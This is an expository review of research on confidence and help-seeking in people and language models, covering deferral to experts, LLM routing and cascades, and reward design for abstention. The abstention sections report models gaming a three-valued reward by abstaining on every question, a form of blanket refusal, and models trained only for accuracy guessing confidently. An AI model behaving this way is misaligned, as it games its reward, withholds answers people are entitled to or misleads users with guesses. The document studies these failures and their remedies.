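Hard questions tend to lower both accuracy and confidence, so it's difficult to tell which one leads a person to ask. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018) separates them by comparing weak visual evidence with evidence that was stronger but more variable. The researchers matched the two conditions so that people were equally accurate in both. When the evidence was more variable, people felt less confident and asked to see more of it. The experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result.

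Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*. People judged colors and could sometimes see the evidence again for a small penalty. The researchers measured confidence on separate trials without that option, so the chance to look again couldn't affect the ratings. Lower confidence predicted more requests to see the evidence again, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and response time.

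These results show that people act on how sure they feel, which can differ from how likely they are to be right. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* gives an example of the harm this can do. When diagnosing diseases, people who had been given a little knowledge sought further information less often than people given none, by about 15 percentage points, and less often than people given more knowledge, by 22 points. A little knowledge may have made them feel that they needed no help.

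Children can make the same mistake even if they act sensibly on their confidence. In *Metacognitive monitoring and help-seeking decisions on mathematical equivalence problems*, 52 schoolchildren were very confident even when their answers were wrong, but their decisions about asking for help were largely strategic. Teaching children to ask when they are unsure would do little good for a child who is sure of a wrong answer.

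### Advice at a price

In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) asked twenty-four participants to judge which of two boxes contained more dots and rate their confidence. Participants could then give up one point to hear which box an advisor would choose. A right final answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five. Dividing all the points by five gives the +1 and −1 scoring used earlier, with 0.2 deducted for advice.

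The experimenters made the advisor about ten percentage points more accurate than the participant. Following the advice on every trial would therefore earn about one extra point per trial, but each request for advice deducted one point. A participant who always requested and followed advice would score about the same as one who never requested it, so participants could do better only by choosing the right trials on which to ask.

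On hard trials, where the advisor was right about 75% of the time, advice was worth buying only if a person's own chance of being right was below 65%. On easy trials, where the advisor was right about 85% of the time, the cutoff was 75%. Someone more likely to be right than the advisor had no reason to buy advice, because they should keep their own answer even if the advisor disagreed.

People bought advice about 80% of the time when they were least confident and almost never when they were most confident. Difficulty didn't predict their requests once the analysis included confidence. People bought advice on 25% of trials on average, but individual rates ranged from 1% to 79%, and those who bought more were not less confident on average.

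How often someone asks is different from how selectively they ask. Selectivity can be measured by pairing a trial on which a person bought advice with one on which they didn't, and checking whether they were less confident on the first. This will be true for half of such pairs if the person chooses at random, and for all of them if the person asks exactly when their confidence is below a fixed level. The average was 77%, and individuals ranged from 41% to 97%. People whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones also tended to ask more selectively.

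Final accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure because it leaves out the points participants spent on advice. Participants who bought more advice had more accurate final answers, as expected when the advisor is better than the participant, so ranking people by accuracy would favor those who asked on nearly every trial.

Buying advice is also different from using it. When free advice contradicted their answer, people switched only 32% of the time. Advice helps less when people ignore a better advisor, so someone who rarely changes their mind may be right to buy less of it. People gave the same advisor's advice more weight when they had paid for it. Pescetelli and colleagues suggest this could be a form of sunk cost fallacy, in which people value something more because they have paid for it. The extra weight helped them, because they had been giving free advice too little.

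The price of advice never changed in this experiment, so we can't tell how strongly it affected people's choices. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* varied the price in a similar dot task, so it could measure sensitivity to price as well as to confidence. It found that more dogmatic people searched less when uncertain, even though the extra evidence was always helpful.

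### Help that teaches and help that finishes the task

A student who copies a classmate's answer and one who asks for a hint may both get full marks, but probably won't do equally well on the next test. In 1981, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished instrumental help, such as a hint, which lets a student go on to solve the problem, from executive help, which replaces the student's own work. Even a hint can replace too much of that work, as it did for the monkeys that learned almost nothing from hinted practice.

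Students also fail to ask for help when they need it. In one survey, Karabenick and Knapp found that students with a moderate need for help sought the most, while those with a high need sought only slightly more than those with a low need. In a later survey, however, they found that students sought more help as their need rose. Embarrassment may partly explain why some students don't ask. *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help* points out that most experiments on metacognition test people alone, whereas a student in class must speak up in front of others. People who feel like impostors are more reluctant to speak up.

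Students using tutoring software can ask for help without other people watching, but they still use help badly. They overuse it to get answers quickly, and they avoid it when it would be useful. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier program, Help Tutor, that uses rules to detect overuse and tells students how to use help properly. Such rules are harder to write for a chatbot, because students can ask it for anything in any words.

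Jin and colleagues recorded 44 undergraduates using a chatbot for web-programming tasks. In fewer than a quarter of their questions, the students specified both what they needed to know and what kind of help they wanted, such as an example or a hint. A chatbot can answer a vague question with a complete solution, so a student who wanted only a hint may receive executive help.

HelpCoach, an add-on for chatbots, prompts students to make vague questions more specific. Researchers compared 20 students who used it with 20 who had only received training beforehand. The students with the add-on wrote more specific questions, even in first drafts, before the program had corrected them, and remembered more a week later. The students had to decide both when to ask and how much help to ask for.

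### What applies to language models

The main experimental designs work for language models with little change. An experimenter can measure the model's confidence before offering help, set a known penalty for asking, and let the model decline to answer without asking for help. The experimenter can also find two sets of questions that the model answers with equal accuracy but different confidence, and check whether it asks for help more often on the set where it is less confident.

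Some comparisons are easier to make with a model than with people. A person remembers a question after seeing it once, so the knowledge experiments needed separate groups to compare the options. A model can get the same question in separate conversations, once with no help available, once with help, and once with help and a way to decline. Measuring confidence when no help is available is especially important, because offering help can change that confidence. Ferguson and colleagues found that people who could look up answers on the internet rated their own knowledge lower than people who couldn't.

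People's reasons for asking or not asking don't easily carry over to language models. A student may stay silent to avoid looking foolish, or ask out of curiosity about the answer. When a model doesn't ask, there is no good reason to attribute this to embarrassment, since its training may have rewarded guessing. A model also doesn't get tired of waiting for a reply, so if time matters, the experimenter has to include it in the penalty for asking.

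Learning also changes the value of help. A student who works through a hint may not need one next time, so asking can be worthwhile even when the current question alone wouldn't justify the trouble. A deployed model usually doesn't change after each conversation. It can use a hint for the rest of that conversation, but it will need it again in the next one unless the system stores it or the developers train the model on it. For such a model, a finished answer from a reliable helper may be better than the hint a teacher would usually prefer to give.

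## From rejecting an input to passing it to an expert

The first theory of when a system should decline to make a decision left out whoever would handle the case afterwards. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, considered pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories, such as scanned digits into the numerals 0 to 9. A system that may reject the hardest inputs makes fewer errors on the rest, and Chow derived the rule that gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections.

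Suppose a correct label has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has a fixed penalty c. If the program's best label has probability p of being right, using it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The program should reject when this is greater than c, which happens when p is below 1 − c. The scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use for abstention gives the same cutoff, with their threshold t equal to 1 − c.

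*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2, where the program should use a label only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%. With two categories, the better label is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a program should never reject anything if c is above 0.5.

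In practice, programmers use an estimate of p in the rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when those estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate cutoff for each category. For example, a program that labels satellite images might be overconfident about forest but not about water. A stricter cutoff for forest would then remove errors without rejecting correct labels for water.

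Even with separate cutoffs, c is still a single number that has to cover everything that follows a rejection. If a clerk reads the rejected digits, c includes both the clerk's pay and the loss from the clerk's mistakes. A single number works if the clerk is equally reliable on every digit, but not if the clerk also misreads the smudged ones that the program rejects.

### Putting the expert into the loss

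In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a program that detects melanoma and can send a patient to a doctor. The program is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its own confidence would send the doctor any patient who might have one. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the program's diagnosis. The doctor may also know some other illness so well that the program should send patients who might have it to the doctor even when it is fairly confident. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) make the general objection that a constant penalty for rejecting an input doesn't take the expert's quality into account.

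Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. It replaces the fixed cost of a rejection with the loss that the expert would incur on that particular input, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the same framework. With a fee for the expert, the loss on one input is:

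L = (1 − r) × ℓ_model + r × (ℓ_expert + c)

Here the deferral decision r is 1 if the input goes to the expert and 0 if the model answers. The losses from the model's answer and the expert's answer are ℓ_model and ℓ_expert, and c is the expert's fee. In the simplest version, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. Because r is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts on any input. If the model is wrong, the expert is right and the fee is 0.1, then L is 1 when the model answers and 0.1 when it defers.

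Nobody knows in advance who will be right, so the decision depends on expected losses. With p and a as before, the expected loss is 1 − p for answering and 1 − a + c for deferring, so the system should defer when a − p is greater than c. The earlier rule used c/2 instead of c only because a right answer there scored two points more than a wrong one.

Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's kind of rejection is a special case of deferring to an expert. If the expert has the same expected loss on every input, that loss and the fee sum to a constant, and the formula reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty. A confidence cutoff is therefore the right rule when the expert is equally good on every input.

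They tested the idea with three simulated decision-makers: one that was highly accurate, one that was strongly biased against a group, and one that was less accurate overall than the model and unreliable on some groups. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, compared with a model that didn't account for who would take over. These tests show that the method can find where a helper tends to err when the data contain such a pattern, but not how regular the errors of real doctors or judges are, since the decision-makers were artificial.

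### Two questions that a confidence cutoff gets wrong

An example shows how many points a cutoff can lose, even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. On question A, the model has a 50% chance of being right and the expert has a 55% chance. On question B, the model has a 60% chance and the expert has a 95% chance. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer adds nothing, and asking the expert subtracts 0.1.

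The model is less confident about A, so any cutoff on confidence will send A to the expert before B. But the expert adds only 0.05 to the expected score on A, which is less than the fee, so asking loses 0.05. On B the expert adds 0.35, and asking gains 0.25 after the fee.

| Rule | Questions sent to the expert | Total expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if confidence is below a cutoff under 50% | Neither | 1.10 |
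| Ask if confidence is below a cutoff between 50% and 60% | A | 1.05 |
| Ask if confidence is below a cutoff over 60% | A and B | 1.30 |
| Ask if the expert adds more than the fee | B | 1.35 |

The best choice is to ask about B alone, but no cutoff produces it. If the expert has time for only one question, the loss is larger, because a cutoff uses the expert's time on A, which makes the total lower than with no expert at all. Better calibration can't fix this, since both confidence levels are already correct.

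### Training a model to defer

The loss above is difficult to train on directly. Language models and image classifiers learn by small adjustments. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each internal number would alter the loss, then changes the numbers in the direction that lowers it. But the deferral decision is always 0 or 1 and flips abruptly between them, so most small changes leave the loss the same and give the program no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag describe the loss as non-convex, which means that it can have many separate low points, and computationally hard to minimize.

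The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the real loss during training. A surrogate should be consistent, meaning that minimizing it perfectly, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, would also give the best decisions under the real loss. Madras and colleagues had made training possible by having the system learn a probability of deferring, which can change gradually. According to Mao and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate was the first consistent one for learning to defer.

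Their method treats "defer" as one more label. A classifier with ten categories gets an eleventh output, and its outputs are shares that add up to 1. On each training example, the loss is:

−log(share of the right label) − e × log(share of "defer")

The value of e is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, training raises only the share of the right label, as in an ordinary classifier. When the expert was right, training also raises the share of "defer", and the two compete. The developer needs the expert's answers on the training examples but no estimate of how likely the expert is to be right.

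At the minimum of this loss, each label's share is proportional to its chance of being right, and the share of "defer" is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose question B has two possible answers, with chances of 0.60 and 0.40, and the expert's chance is 0.95. The shares are then about 31%, 21% and 49%, so the system defers because "defer" has the largest share. It would also defer on A, where "defer" gets 35% and each answer gets 32%, which is correct as long as there is no fee for asking the expert. A more general version of the loss takes the fee into account. With a fee of 0.1, each answer to A gets about 34% and "defer" about 31%, so the system answers A itself and still defers on B.

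A simpler approach is to train the model without regard to the expert, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer whenever the expert's predicted chance of being right is higher than the first model's. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this also leads to the best decisions in the ideal case, but show how it can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything.

In their example, the inputs fall into two groups. The expert is always right on the larger group, whose pattern is too complicated for a model that can only separate categories with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably do badly on both. A model trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

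Joint training thus changes what the model is good at, which matters most for a small model built to work with a particular expert. People who deploy language models usually start from a finished, general-purpose model. The systems described next leave that model unchanged and add a rule for when to call for help.

### Routers and cascades

A large language model can cost many times as much per question as a small one, so a company that runs both has to decide which questions need the large one. In the systems below, a separate component makes that decision and the small model has no choice in the matter. (You and colleagues have tested an outside rule of this kind against the choices that models make themselves.)

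A router reads the question and sends it to one of the models. A cascade runs the small model first and calls the large one only if the answer fails a check. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) cites a well-known example of each. RouteLLM is a router trained on data about which model's answers people preferred. FrugalGPT is a cascade that runs models from the cheapest upward and stops when a scoring program rates an answer good enough. Other cascades send the same question to cheap models and call a stronger one when the answers disagree.

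Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one 10 cents, and the small model fails on 30 questions in 100. A perfect router would send exactly those 30 to the large model, for a total of 370 cents. A perfect cascade would cost 400 cents, because it tries the small model first on every question, including the 30 it fails. In practice, cascades can still do better than routers, because the small model's answer is evidence of whether it can handle the question, while a router has only the surface cues in the question.

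Neither arrangement necessarily estimates how much the large model would improve the answer. If the check measures only the quality of the small model's answer, the cascade will waste calls to the large model on questions that neither model can solve, as the confidence cutoff did on question A.

### Buying part of an answer

Routers and cascades get either a complete answer from the expert model or none. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) developed LLM Shepherding, a method of buying only the beginning of an answer. Companies charge for a model's output by the token, a word or piece of a word, and let customers limit how many tokens come back. Dong and colleagues set a low limit, add the truncated response to the question, and have the small model write its own complete answer. The truncated response serves as a hint, like the blinking border in the monkeys'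 picture task.

At the prices above, a hint that is 30% of the large model's response costs about 3 cents. The small model's answer costs another cent, for a total of 4 cents instead of 10. (This ignores the smaller charge for reading the question.) A 90% hint would cost 9 cents, and the small model's answer would bring the total back to 10, saving nothing.

The researchers used Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the small and large models. They tested the pair on two sets of math problems and two sets of programming tasks. In math, even the shortest hints raised accuracy. In programming, hints shorter than about 40% of the full response gave no reliable improvement, so buying a short hint for those tasks could waste money.

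For each question, the small model received hints ranging from 0% to 90% of the large model's response, in steps of 10%. The shortest hint that led to a good answer was recorded as the amount of help the question needed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 80.6% of questions needed no hint, and the rest needed between 10% and 90% of the response.

Predicting the hint length directly would work poorly with so many zeros, so Dong and colleagues split the prediction into two stages. The predictor first estimates the probability that the small model needs a hint. If that probability is high enough, it then predicts how many tokens to request. It learns the second stage only from questions that needed a hint. If the predicted length is above a set limit, the system skips the hint and uses the large model's full answer.

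The 80.6% figure also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of such a predictor's value. A predictor that never requested a hint would be right on about four in five questions but would never help with the rest. Dong and colleagues instead measured the whole system's accuracy relative to its cost.

The system can predict the hint from the question alone, like a router, or after the small model has tried to answer, like a cascade. In the second version, the small model answers two or three times, and the system considers a hint only if the answers don't agree well enough. On all four sets of tasks, this version reached 90% of the large model's accuracy at a lower cost than any router or cascade in the comparison. At default settings, it cost 33% to 65% less than using the large model for everything.

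The two stages correspond to different parts of the decision rule. The first estimates only whether the small model will fail alone, which depends on p. The second accounts for the benefit of help, through the length of hint that worked. If no partial hint worked, the researchers recorded the question in the training data as needing the full response. A question that even the large model gets wrong could therefore be recorded this way too, unless their later filtering of outliers removed it.

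### Deferring one step at a time

An agent that has to find a mug, wash it and put it on a shelf makes dozens of decisions but may need help with only a few. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) lets a small model run such tasks and hand single steps to a large one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above a cutoff, the large model chooses the action instead, and the small model resumes at the next step.

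They calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the small model gave the tokens in its response. To find out where in the response to measure it, they collected 2,411 steps from 100 household tasks and had another language model judge which steps were sensible. Uncertainty about the chosen action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. On one measure, a random mistaken step had higher uncertainty than a random sensible one 71% of the time when they measured the action, and 60% when they measured the reasoning.

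The main result is that a small model could match the large model's performance on the whole task by handing it about 15% of decisions. But part of this improvement comes from having a better model make any of the decisions, even ones chosen at random. In MiniGrid, a test in which an agent moves around a simple grid, one small model succeeded in 85.5% of episodes alone. With help from GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 95% when the steps to hand over were chosen based on its uncertainty, and in 93% when they were chosen at random. That difference is four episodes out of 200, too few to show that choosing by uncertainty works better than choosing at random.

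The researchers decided how many calls to the large model they wanted per episode and chose the cutoff that would produce about that many, rather than setting a penalty for each call. The cutoff applies only to the small model's uncertainty, so the rule doesn't account for whether the large model would choose a better action. It leaves out what Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage, which is how much stepping in at that moment would change the outcome.

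### Handing over in the middle of an answer

Shaikh applies the same idea within a single answer. A small model may show signs of trouble halfway through a long solution, and finishing a bad answer wastes money. Shaikh's method continually estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right, and passes the question to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low. Because a model can be confident and wrong, the method learns from earlier answers how signals such as uncertainty about the next token relate to whether the final answer is right.

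If the only alternative is to finish the answer, the system should hand over when:

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

B is the current estimate of success, and q is the stronger model's chance of being right. The penalty is γ for a handover, L for a wrong final answer, and κ for each further step. The small model has completed t of T steps.

Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 10 for a wrong answer, 2 for a handover, and 0.01 for each of the answer's 100 steps. At the start, the system should hand over if B is below 0.8. The cutoff falls to 0.75 halfway through and 0.7 at the end, because a later handover avoids fewer steps. At the last step, the formula is the ordinary rule for deferral, with the handover penalty divided by the penalty for an error.

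This version hands over too readily because it ignores the option of waiting. A few more steps might show that the answer is going well, and the system can still hand over later. Shaikh proves that the best policy also uses a cutoff at each step, under the simplifying assumption that the signals are independent of each other given whether the answer will succeed.

Shaikh's central result is an upper bound on the loss that a badly calibrated estimate can cause. He concludes from it that better calibration matters more than a cleverer router. A first test, with a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger one of 7 billion, confirmed two of three predictions made in advance. Handing over during generation did better than deciding after a complete answer for the same budget, and the estimate became better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed. The test used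 one constant cutoff, so it didn't cover the more elaborate policy.

The conclusion about calibration also assumes that q has the same value whatever has happened so far, so the stronger model is equally reliable on the questions the small model is failing and on those it is handling well. If the stronger model's accuracy varies as it did between questions A and B, even a perfectly calibrated B will sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

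### When the expert is busy

Human experts can fall behind on the questions they review, and a fixed fee for each deferral doesn't account for that. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model whose uncertain answers join a queue for human experts. Each deferral incurs the expert's fee and adds waiting time, both for that question and for later ones. The best policy still defers when the model's chance of being right is below a cutoff, but the cutoff falls as the queue grows.

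In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts are always right and can finish one question in 35% of rounds. If there were no waiting, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Under their formulas, the cutoff for the final round is about 69% when the queue is empty and about 35% when four questions are already waiting. An answer with a 50% chance of being right should therefore go to the expert in the first case and straight to the user in the second.

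The queue also affects learning. The system gets feedback on an answer only if it deferred the question, and only after an expert has reviewed it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start accepting all answers at that level and never get the feedback that would show most are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest estimate of accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so the system defers more at first and stops when the evidence justifies it.

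They compared methods by regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy that knows the model's true accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, they had each model answer every question 20 times and used the agreement between answers as its confidence. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method. On two sets of math problems, where agreement was more informative, the same approach was competitive with their basic method.

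### When the model can correct the expert

In all the work described so far, a system that defers returns the expert's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the system correct the answer after consulting the expert. They study numerical prediction, where errors are often regular enough to correct. For example, a weather model might follow changes in temperature well but always forecast too high.

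Suppose a system's own forecasts have an average squared error of 9. An outside forecaster is always about 4 degrees too high, and this constant bias accounts for 16 of its average squared error of 17. Each outside forecast costs 2. If the system uses these forecasts unchanged, the total cost is 17 + 2 = 19, so it should never buy one. If the system subtracts 4 degrees from each, the error falls to 1 and the total cost to 3, which is lower than the 9 from its own forecasts.

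As with a hint or a search, the measure of success is the accuracy of the final answer. But the system needs practice to learn the correction. Its early corrections are poor, which makes the forecaster look worse than it is, and if the system stops requesting forecasts, it gets no more examples to learn from. Montreuil and colleagues account for this by estimating how much of the early error comes from unfinished learning and by favoring requests whose value is still uncertain.

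Their method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the expert's answer unchanged, on one artificial data set and three based on weather records. As the fee on one of the weather sets rose to fifty times its original level, the share of rounds in which the method bought a forecast fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its cost advantage over the best competitor shrank from about 8% to about 0.2%.

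## Training language models to say they do not know

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers teaches it to guess. If a correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, "I don't know" can never score better than a guess. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but it stopped abstaining and answered the other 43.7% of questions incorrectly. Developers can restore abstention by labeling the questions on which the model should abstain or by changing how many points each type of response earns.

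### Labeling what the model knows

The labeling methods date mostly from 2024, and researchers now use them mainly as a comparison for newer ones. They first sample the model's answers to find out which questions it can answer correctly. They then use supervised training on each question, paired with the right answer if the model could give it and with "I don't know" if it couldn't.

Gul and colleagues rebuilt two of these methods, *Alignment for Honesty* and a preference method based on work by Cheng and colleagues. They had their model answer each training question ten times and used 10% accuracy as the cutoff between known and unknown questions.

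Suppose the question is "In what year did the Tay Bridge collapse?" and the model answers 1879 twice, 1878 five times and 1887 three times. The right answer is 1879, so its accuracy is 20% and the question counts as known. The simpler version of Alignment for Honesty pairs the question with "1879". A second version includes the question several times, mixing right answers and abstentions according to the model's accuracy. Here that might mean two copies with "1879" and eight with "I abstain". Preference training shows the model both responses and trains it to favor "1879", or "I abstain" if all ten answers had been wrong.

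The results below are for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Natural Questions. The last two columns cover questions that the untrained model always got wrong or always got right.

| Method | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Abstained when always wrong | Abstained when always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 23.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 15.6% |
| Alignment for Honesty, one label | 21.7% | 43.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
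| Alignment for Honesty, several labels | 14.7% | 54.8% | 87.9% | 35.8% |
| Preference training | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 12.9% |

Preference training best separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not. Using several labels per question made the model abstain on slightly more of the questions it could not answer, but also on over a third of those it had always answered correctly.

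All of these methods except the version with several labels need a cutoff, which implies a penalty for wrong answers even if nobody chose one deliberately. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with a 20% chance of knowing the Tay Bridge date would score −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Teaching it to answer at 10% makes sense only if a wrong answer loses no more than about a ninth of what a right one earns.

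*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule for its own labeled comparison, labeling a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly will be right at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, so this rule would usually train it to answer.

Labels also go out of date. They record what the model knew before training, and training changes that.

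### Why a reward for abstaining can collapse

Reinforcement learning does not need labels of this kind. The model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual scheme for abstention gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values used earlier.

Gul and colleagues tried this reward on three sets of questions. On all three, the model was abstaining on everything within 25 training steps.

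Blanket abstention is an easy way for the model to raise its reward. Even after training for accuracy, it could answer only about 26% of Natural Questions from memory. Answering everything at that accuracy earns an average of 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0. A selective model could do better than either. For example, a model with a 90% chance of being right on 20 of every 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other 80 would also average 26%, but by answering only the first 20 it would earn an average of 0.16 per question across all 100. To do this, it would have to learn which questions it is likely to get right, whereas blanket abstention only requires repeating one phrase.

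The training method makes the problem worse. Most of these studies use GRPO, which has the model respond to the same question several times and compares each response's score with the group's average. If six of eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions, which score 0, become more likely. Abstaining scores above average whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which happens often with a model that is right a quarter of the time. Once every response is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model can't learn from comparing them.

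Collapse isn't inevitable, though. Wei and colleagues used the same three values to train a Llama model on factual questions. Averaged over four test sets, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its right answers barely changed, from 32.1% to 31.0%. By the calculation above, this model also started well below zero.

The studies scored answers differently during training. Gul and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, which can count "in December 1879" as wrong when the reference is "1879". This makes answering look even less worthwhile than it is. Wei and colleagues also saw the model abstain on most questions when they scored by exact match. A better judge doesn't always prevent this. Gao and colleagues used a large language model as the judge, and their model still abstained on every question when each training step used a batch of 64. The early drop in accuracy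 was less severe with larger batches.

Their remedy, KARL, changes the reward for abstaining according to whether any response in the group is right. If one is, the model loses a point for abstaining, as it does for a wrong answer. If none is, it earns a point for abstaining. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the ordinary reward for accuracy, under which a group of only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model. The second stage uses only the new reward. When the researchers used the ordinary reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

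These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions, with the total score per 100 questions worked out for two penalties.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, 1 point lost per error | Score, 2 points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −71.9 |
| Accuracy only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −31.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 11.9 |
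| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | 9.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL strikes the best balance, but that depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with KARL give more right answers than those trained with the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones, so KARL scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. If a wrong answer loses less than half a point, training for accuracy alone scores higher than both.

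### Changing the penalty for error

*TIAR* (2026) describes a method that adapts to the difficulty of each question, so developers don't have to specify a level of risk. But a model can't judge from a question's difficulty how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model should be more cautious with a question about a drug dose than with an equally hard one in a pub quiz.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose Reinforced Hesitation, a method with an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. A wrong answer loses λ points, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That cutoff is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for 5, and 95% for 20.

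A small Qwen model was trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

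With a penalty of 10 for each error, the model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but this had fallen to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and didn't recover, although a model of its size could learn a better policy. The model trained at 10 would have averaged 0.559 points a puzzle even if each error lost 20, while a model that always abstains gets 0.

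The method also worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. At a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and answered only about 63% of all problems correctly. Compared with no penalty, it lost roughly three right answers for each error avoided. That tradeoff is good if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but it would be poor for homework help.

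Telling a finished model about the penalty is much less effective. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Yet the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even where they got more than 10% wrong. Newer models may respond better. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and did worse than the separate models trained for each penalty.

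### Questions with missing information

Some questions have no answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a math problem that asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. A useful response would point out that y is undefined.

The reward gives 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and a full point if the model also identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" loses 1. After training with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named the missing information on 55.1%. It also said "I don't know" to 20.4% of the answerable questions, up from 18.8%. When trained without the penalty for saying this, it did so on 36.2% of them.

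Much of this improvement was possible with prompting alone. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them with an unanswerable question, raised the original model's abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning added a smaller gain and also improved accuracy on the answerable questions.

The reward depends on whether the question has an answer, not on whether the model knows it. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention −1, so a model that does not know the answer scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. This reward cannot teach a model the limits of its own knowledge. A missing definition is also visible in the question, so a model could learn to abstain based on that surface cue, much as the dolphin could have learned to skip tones of medium pitch.

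### Does confidence cause abstention?

Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models describes conflicting evidence on whether models can judge their own confidence well. A good confidence estimate helps only if the model uses it when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using a design based on the animal experiments.

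The researchers first ran forced trials, in which GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o's confidence on the forced trials predicted which questions it would skip. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was responding only to surface cues.

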